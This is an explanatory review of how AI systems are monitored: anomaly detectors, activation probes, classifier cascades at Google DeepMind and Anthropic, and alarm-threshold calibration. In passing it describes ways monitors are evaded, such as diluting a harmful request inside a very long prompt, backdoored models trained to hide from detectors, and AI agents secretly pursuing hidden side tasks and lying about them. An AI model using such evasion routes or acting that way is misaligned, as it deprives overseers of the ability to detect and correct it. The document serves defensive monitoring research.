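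In Christiano's plan, researchers would start with cases known to be free of tampering and explain how the model's internal calculations produce the picture in those cases. They would then check whether the same explanation holds for each new case. They would flag an ordinary input if the model handled it in a new way, but not a strange input that the model handled in the usual way. The operator could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

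ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano saw a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. The experiments on language models therefore rely on the simpler assumption that unusual processing produces activations that are statistical outliers. This can fail because a model might use a different method while its activations stay within the normal range, or a harmless new kind of question might push them outside it.

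### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original test, which is built from 12 sets of questions. In the addition task, the prompt contains a sum and a name, and the model says whether the sum is right. The model has learned to answer correctly when the name is Alice, but to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high when the name is Bob. For Bob, it therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and its answer for Bob depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer by chance.

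Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested it on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer. The detector then measured the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs on each test question from their outputs on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

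The AUROC doesn't reflect a problem with setting the threshold, which Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 10 for Alice's easy questions, 13 for her hard ones and 16 for Bob's hard ones. The AUROC between the two hard groups is 0.98, but a threshold of 11.6, which flags 5% of the easy questions, would also flag 91% of Alice's hard ones. To set a usable threshold, the operator would need hard questions that the model is known to have handled normally, but the test assumes that none are available.

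### Detectors that read the name

In the original test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could score perfectly by flagging every prompt that lacked "Alice", without using any information about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They trained the models on 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names, but put only four of the Alice-like names in the detector's reference set. They tested the detector on the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names, so every test name was in the models' training data but not in the detector's reference set.

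With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did no better on any task except modular addition, and it often did much worse. The detector in the original test had probably relied partly on the name.

The new names do not remove the shortcut completely, because the model has to represent whether a name is Bob-like to apply the right rule. A detector may pick up that category even when the rule has little effect on the answer. This seems to have happened with modular addition on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks where training failed to produce the quirk, yet their best detector separated the two groups of names perfectly.

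The detectors also flagged Bob-like prompts about as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agreed, and 0.790 where they disagreed. Flagging both is correct in Christiano's sense, since the model uses the wrong method either way. But a reviewer who sees only the question and answer would find nothing wrong with many of the flagged cases.

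### Online and offline detection

An online detector scores each prompt using only the trusted reference set, so it can raise an alarm the first time a model misbehaves. This setting matches live monitoring. An offline detector also has a collection of unlabelled test prompts, some anomalous, and can look for patterns across them. It suits an operator who reviews past traffic to catch more of the same behaviour later.

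The best offline score, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. Suppose Bob's prompts lie 4 units from Alice's in some direction. The variance in that direction is 5 if Bob's prompts make up half of the test prompts, which stands out, but only 1.016 if they make up one in a thousand, which makes the direction nearly impossible to find. Bob's prompts were common in these tests, so the offline results provide little evidence about rare misbehaviour. T3's batch features have a similar weakness.

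### Results by model and task

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and the newer, more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares quantum entropy with an online score, the local outlier factor, which measures whether a point has more empty space around it than its neighbours do. Both scores use activations and combine results from several layers. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not properly learned the quirk.

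| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 0.999* | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
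| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622* | 0.583* |
| Implication between sentences | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571* | 0.558* |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386* | 0.572* |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Llama's online average is 0.762, but the five arithmetic tasks score above 0.91 and the other five below 0.59. An operator who tested the monitor only on arithmetic would expect it to be excellent, but on other tasks it might perform little better than chance.

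The averages also exaggerate the difference between the models. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where the model had not learned the quirk, but the published averages match the individual results only if those cases are included. Excluding the three marked tasks raises Llama's offline average from 0.791 to 0.904 and its online average from 0.762 to 0.843.

Some of the difference remains on the five tasks that both models learned and that have results for both, where the offline averages are 0.995 for Mistral and 0.865 for Llama. Most of this gap comes from the questions about city populations. Llama did learn to answer these differently for Bob-like names, yet all ten online detectors had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58.

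The science questions have a separate flaw. More than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 99% of those in the test set were "false". Even a normal test question therefore differed sharply from the trusted set. The population questions had the same problem, but Mistral's detectors still worked on them.

Two methods that do not measure distance from the reference set did worse on Mistral. One rephrased the question to suggest a different answer and measured how much the model's answer changed; its average AUROC was 0.506. The other used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and scored 0.642.

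### What made a task detectable

EleutherAI found that the separation between Alice's and Bob's activations explained much of the variation in the Mahalanobis results. It measured this at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test prompts together. In the version of this analysis by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

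An operator cannot calculate $S$ in advance, because doing so requires examples of the unusual behaviour. EleutherAI also tried the total variance of the model's outputs, which needs no such examples, but that variance accounted for only about 21% of the variation in separation.

A larger change in behaviour usually made detection easier, but sentiment was hard for most detectors even though the models had clearly learned the quirk.

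### Combining detectors that fail on the same tasks

Johnston and colleagues tried many ways of scoring activations, and most gave nearly the same results. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a score based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The score counts features that are active in the new prompt but never were in the reference set.

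These correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, though not necessarily on the same prompts. If several detectors perform at chance because the activations contain no usable difference, averaging their scores does not improve detection. This seems to be the case for Llama on the population task.

Attribution estimates how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affects the answer. It approximates how the balance between "yes" and "no" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. Attribution detectors were less closely correlated with the other methods, with a correlation of 0.60 between one of them and the Mahalanobis detector. They sometimes did slightly better than chance where activation detectors did not. But attribution needs a backward pass through the model to calculate gradients, which a serving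 system does not normally run.

EleutherAI tested two simple combinations on Mistral. One joined the two sets of measurements before computing a Mahalanobis distance, and the other averaged the two scores.

| AUROC | Activations | Attribution | Joined | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
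| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

Neither combination beat activations alone on average. Joining the measurements worked on the hemisphere task but failed on the sentence task, probably because thousands of activation coordinates swamped a few dozen attribution values. Averaging worked only on the sentence task. The two signals complement each other on these tasks, but an operator would need labelled examples to know which one to trust.

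Johnston and colleagues conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests. EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging" and gave the work a lower priority because Llama had developed clear quirks that the detectors missed. The study tested only two models, which is too few to show whether detection gets harder as models become more capable.

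### Comparing mechanisms more directly

Two studies from 2026 come closer to Christiano's idea of comparing how a model handles different inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure the model's loss (how poorly it predicts its original output) on a new prompt and on a set of trusted prompts. If the prompts depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests an anomaly.

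Their hardest test used a backdoor that made the model hostile when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method reached 0.982. On a second model, trained to hide its backdoor from the Mahalanobis detector, the scores were 0.660 and 1.000.

They also report a perfect score on quirky addition, but this was an easy version of the test. The training and test questions were equally difficult, the only names were Alice and Bob, and the score was offline. Simple activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on the harder version. The tasks those detectors failed on would be a better test.

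The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one high-end graphics processor, averaged over a batch that ran for nearly seven hours. Checking a million prompts a day would occupy about 300 such processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on prompts that a cheap activation monitor has already flagged. That would reduce the computation, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would miss most of the software-engineer cases unless it also flagged most of the ordinary traffic.

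In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. An odd prompt that both models process the same way should get a low score. Scoring prompts by their distance from a reference set doesn't guarantee this.

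For eight backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless prompts. The method is meant for auditing a finished model, with a person reading the highest-scoring prompts from a fixed pool of 5,180. To use it live, an operator would also have to run the second model on every prompt, roughly doubling the computation if the two models are the same size.

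## Probes in production at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The activation monitors known to run on live traffic are probes, each trained to recognise one kind of harm. Google DeepMind's probes screen prompts to Gemini for requests for help with cyber attacks. Anthropic's probe screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Engineers trained both companies' probes on labelled examples of harm, and none of the probes measures how unusual a prompt is.

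The success of these probes is therefore no evidence that an alarm for atypical inputs would work. But building one would involve the same engineering problems, including how to combine scores from up to a million tokens, where to set the threshold and who reviews the flagged inputs.

### From a million token scores to one

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described building research probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models, and using what they learned to help put probes into Google's products. Each probe reads the activations from a layer halfway through the model. In most versions, a small neural network transforms each token's activation, and a weighted sum of the result gives that token's score. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short.

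The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose an ordinary token scores −2, a token in a harmful request scores 8, and the probe flags any average above 0. A harmful request of 50 tokens averages 8 on its own. If the user hides it in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code, the average is −1.999. Without the request it would be −2, so no practical threshold could separate the two prompts.

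An attention probe learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its learned importance, the combined score is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The real probes add up several such averages, called heads, but one head is enough to show the problem. Suppose each harmful token's importance is 8 points higher than an ordinary token's, which makes its weight about 3,000 times as large. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 50 harmful tokens get 99% of the weight, and the prompt scores 7.9. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 get only 14%, and the score falls to −0.6.

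Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing short attack requests before, after or among large amounts of public code. The averaged linear probe missed 99% of these attacks, compared with 14% of attacks in short prompts, and the attention probe missed 88%, compared with 10%. The researchers write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but in their main results the attention probe raised none on ordinary long prompts.

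Taking a maximum avoids the dilution, because ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score of the most suspicious passage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already used this idea at Anthropic to detect requests about biological weapons. Their probe keeps a running score, which it updates at each token by averaging it with that token's own score. The prompt's final score is the highest value the running score reaches. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation, while the same probe with plain averaging did worse than a classifier that needed 0.6%.

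Kramár and colleagues tried several other repairs. Their MultiMax probes add up the highest token score from each head. The probe they selected for further experiments slides a 10-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. In the example above, this gives a score of 8 however long the prompt is.

| Way of combining tokens | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
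|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Highest running score, linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| MultiMax, on a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
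| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

Some of the repairs catch nearly every long attack but also flag a large share of ordinary long prompts. A longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If this happened independently to one token in a million, the probe would flag 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Averaging scores over 10 tokens removes many of these isolated high scores. Kramár and colleagues also chose the thresholds on short prompts and then applied them to long ones, which probably made the problem worse.

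The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, because the published percentages are consistent with 7 misses in a test of 231 attacks. The probe did worse on conversations in which a user gradually works up to a harmful request, missing 26% of them. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. The choice of aggregation mattered much less when test data resembled training data. On a set of public benchmarks of this kind, where test prompts were not much longer than training prompts, the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

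### The threshold rule

The tenfold weight that Kramár and colleagues gave to false alarms on ordinary traffic is part of a weighted error, which they minimised to choose the threshold. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. According to their list of datasets, they set the thresholds on ordinary prompts and attacks only. The rule therefore comes down to finding the threshold with the lowest value of

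$$\frac{50F+5M}{55}$$

where $F$ is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and $M$ is the share of attacks missed. The weight of 2 matters only when they compare methods on the test data.

If one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, and a lower one flags 1.5% and misses 4%, their weighted errors are 1.55% and 1.73%. The rule therefore selects the higher threshold, even though that threshold misses three times as many attacks. Kramár and colleagues accept this because attacks are rare.

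The rule tolerates more false alarms than its weights suggest, because it weighs error rates rather than numbers of cases. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the false-alarm rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, one missed attack still counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

In an earlier version of the selection rule, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The type of probe selected this way flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final rule, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 10% of long ones instead of 3%. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because they found these miss rates too high.

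But on a busy service, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces too many flags for people to check them all, and the selected probe also flagged about 7% of short, harmless security questions. A second model can check the flagged inputs automatically.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, a language model classifies the prompt.

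To find good thresholds, the researchers start with the language model deciding every case. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as attacks. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. The error sometimes falls, because the probe correctly classifies some cases that the language model gets wrong.

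With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best setting sent Flash about 8% of cases and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost. An appendix gives the share for this setting as about 3% and doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all cases cost the same, that cascade could send Flash at most 2% of them, so this figure probably belongs to a different pair of thresholds. All these shares come from research datasets and could differ on live traffic.

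Anthropic's earlier study used a simpler cascade with one threshold, in which the second model checks everything above it. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per prompt, the second costs $C_2$ and a share $f$ of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average cost is

$$C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second model and passes on 5% of prompts, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the second model on every prompt. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades outperformed the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since a probe with a low threshold can screen out many prompts that the large classifier would wrongly flag while letting most real attacks through to it.

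### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's later system also monitors the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that runs while the model generates text and can trigger a check partway through an answer. The probe was trained on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is allowed. A larger classifier scored each conversation for harm, and these scores were the probe's training labels.

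For each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector and computes a weighted sum of its entries. For a model of the example size, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Using fewer layers made the probe less accurate.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question, and only one may later become harmful. If training gave every token the label of its conversation, the probe would learn to score the shared opening about halfway between harmless and harmful.

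To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful conversation are −3, −1 and 4. Their weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. If the same scores occur in a harmless conversation, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, and training pushes that score down. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it needs less memory.

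Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about such weapons. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

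The production system combines the two. The probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. For these, the final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score still counts at this stage because its errors differ from the classifier's. On attack data, the two agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −4 combine to 0.4, so a low classifier score doesn't necessarily outweigh a high probe score. In the Gemini cascade, a high enough probe score decides the outcome by itself. In this system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't block one without the classifier.

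From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning that its decisions had no effect on users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the second stage would clear more than 99% of what the probe escalated.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
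|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the single classifier that reads the whole exchange, and only part of it comes from the probe. Replacing that classifier with the two-classifier cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software. Adding the probe cut it by a further factor of 8. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

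Its refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original version of its classifiers, but slightly above the 0.036% of the cascade without a probe. In production, the probe therefore mainly reduces computing costs, not refusals. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system caught. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flags were right. Determined attackers remain a problem for both companies' monitors.

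### What happens after the second model

In both papers, the probe sends uncertain cases to another model. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request "to a manager", though the second stage is also a classifier. Neither paper describes a person checking the result before the user gets an answer or a refusal. Both companies use human review elsewhere, and some of their 2026 disclosures describe how it works.

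*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to a review queue for live traffic. After each response, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude names any harm, explains it in one sentence and gives a priority score for human review. Like a probe, the system reuses computation from the original conversation, but it produces text that a reviewer can read instead of a score computed from activations.

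On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human reviewers, and do not show how many flags a person reads. At that false-alarm rate, reviewers would need the priority score to decide which flags to read first. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

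Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for access with fewer automatic blocks. This programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026. The programme is mostly unavailable on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support such review. The page doesn't specify which flags come from probes.

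In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment during its internal tests of new models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the block is automatic, safety does not depend on how quickly the person responds. Automatic blocking is easier to use in an internal test than on a public service, where ending a task by mistake would affect a customer.

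Human review can also happen after the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described a second layer of monitoring that could use stronger classifiers because no user was waiting for the result. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review concerning activity to work out what the user was doing, and the company bans the accounts involved. A reviewer at this stage can examine a pattern of behaviour across many conversations.

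People may read very little of a large body of traffic. In one incident, reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. When the company checked the exchanges afterwards, a model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one in 111,000, and staff read 62 plus a sample of 30. This was a retrospective check of contractor traffic, not routine monitoring of customers, but it also used models to reduce the traffic to an amount people could handle.

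Google has published less about this step. Google (2026) says it uses automated systems and human reviews to detect misuse of its consumer products, but does not connect these reviews to the Gemini probes. In these accounts, neither company reports what share of probe alarms reaches a person or how often reviewers agree with the alarms.

### Probes and text monitors on sabotage by AI agents

Recent work suggests that probes can match text monitors on harder tasks than recognising forbidden topics. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to catch AI agents that secretly work on something the user did not ask for. These agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line.

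Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. To apply the probes to an agent, the researchers add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No" is a lie, which the probe should detect.

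The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for hidden sabotage, and 0.980 on BashArena, a second set. The strongest text monitors that read only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3.

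The comparison leaves out the strongest possible text monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked some of the requests. A company using its own model without those blocks might get better results. A monitor that could also read the agent's reasoning would have more information.

In a separate test, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes had information that no text monitor could get. They used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one of them had it. The models' transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe told the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. But training a probe was not always necessary. Across eight models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying a lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same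 as the probe's 0.908.

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend monitoring risky models with probes, but warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments. Their false-alarm rate was about 1% because they set each threshold to flag that share of the harmless steps in the test itself. The rate could be higher on new traffic.

The rate also applies to each step, so a long harmless task is much more likely to set off an alarm than a short one. On BashArena's long tasks, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That question describes the misbehaviour built into the test, and an operator monitoring live agents would not know in advance which misbehaviour to ask about.

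## Setting the alarm threshold: an audit of four monitors

An operator has to set the threshold using earlier cases and learns only later whether the false-alarm rate holds, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues set it on the same cases they used to judge the monitor. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud tested trained probes under the operator's condition in four settings. Monitors that combined activations with text had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96, but none met Gao's standard for a usable alarm, which included catching at least 80% of the target cases at false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%.

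Gao separates three questions that AUROC leaves open: whether there are enough normal cases to certify a threshold at the target false-alarm rate, whether that threshold catches enough of the cases that matter, and whether the false-alarm rate stays on target when new traffic arrives.

### Same AUROC, different alarms

Suppose 8% of normal cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. A random harmful case then scores above a random normal case 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator must set the threshold within that top 8%. Every harmful case scores below that threshold, so the monitor catches none of them.

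Now suppose half of the harmful cases score above all normal cases, and the other half score above only 84% of normal cases. The AUROC is again 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of normal cases catches half of the harmful cases.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, using an objective that considered only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The example shows that the worse alarm can have the higher AUROC. It doesn't establish a better way to train alarms, because Gao had already seen the test results by then and a similar attempt for the 5% target cut detection from 72% to 57%.

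Detection at a fixed threshold is also less stable than AUROC. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors of manufacturing defects in images. Across three ways of splitting the data, one detector's AUROC varied by about 0.006 around an average of 0.974, but the share of small defects it caught ranged from 46% to 88%.

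### How many normal cases a threshold needs

Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of a sample of normal cases exceed does not reliably keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets. The true false-alarm rate was above 5% about half the time, because a random sample contains too few high scores about as often as too many.

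To be more certain, the operator has to set the threshold higher. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and $m$ the number of independent normal cases in the calibration set. The highest threshold that the sample itself provides is its top score, with an alarm only for cases that score above it. This threshold is too low only if none of the $m$ cases came from the top share $\alpha$ of all normal scores. Each case misses that top share with probability $1-\alpha$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this risk at or below $\delta$ requires

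$$m \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate and a risk of at most 5%, the formula gives 59 cases, since $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.0485. For small $\alpha$, it gives roughly $3/\alpha$ cases at the same risk.

| Target false-alarm rate | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for the target to hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
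| 2% | 149 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The last column gives the minimum for a guarantee that holds only on average, like the one Hennhöfer and colleagues describe. With 19 cases and the threshold at the top score, the average rate is 5%, but a particular operator has a 38% chance of a rate above 5%. This weaker guarantee allows a lower threshold than the stronger one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, and in its experiments monitors using the weaker guarantee caught more unsafe outputs.

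With more than the minimum number of cases, the operator can choose a lower-ranked score. The score ranked $r$ from the top is too low only if fewer than $r$ of the calibration cases fall in the top share $\alpha$. The probability of this is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

and the rule is to use the largest $r$ for which it stays at or below $\delta$. Take 100 normal cases and a 5% target. At the second-highest score, the risk of exceeding the target is 3.7%, and at the third-highest it is 11.8%. The rule therefore selects the second-highest. If no rank qualifies, the operator has no certified threshold at that target.

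A small calibration set reduces detection. A threshold at rank $r$ has an average false-alarm rate of $r/(m+1)$, which is only 2% in this example, although the operator would accept 5%. With 1,000 normal cases, the threshold would be about the 39th-highest score, and the average false-alarm rate would be 3.9%. This lower threshold would catch more harmful cases at the same confidence level.

The rule works for any score, including intrinsic dimension and distance from a reference set. It needs no examples of harm, but the normal cases must be independent and resemble future traffic. A hundred prompts from one template may provide little more information than a single case. A few undetected attacks in the calibration set can also push the threshold too high, so someone should at least check the highest-scoring cases.

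A busy chat service can easily find 3,000 such cases, but researchers often use far fewer to calibrate their detectors. Min and colleagues used 200 prompts for their leave-one-out calibration, which is too few to certify a false-alarm rate below 1.5% at any threshold.

A certified threshold can still exceed its false-alarm limit by chance. Deng used 150 normal images to certify thresholds at a 10% false-alarm rate, then tested them on 786 new ones. In one of six tests on magnetic tiles, the detector flagged 12.3% of the normal images. This is consistent with the certificate, which only limits how often such failures occur across repeated calibrations.

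### One task with ten chances to raise an alarm

All these numbers refer to one case, and an AI agent may give the monitor many chances to raise an alarm during a single task. If each of $n$ independent readings has a false-alarm rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per reading and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% with five readings, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. But readings of the same task are rarely independent. With ten readings, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. The rate per reading is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks a reviewer will have to check.

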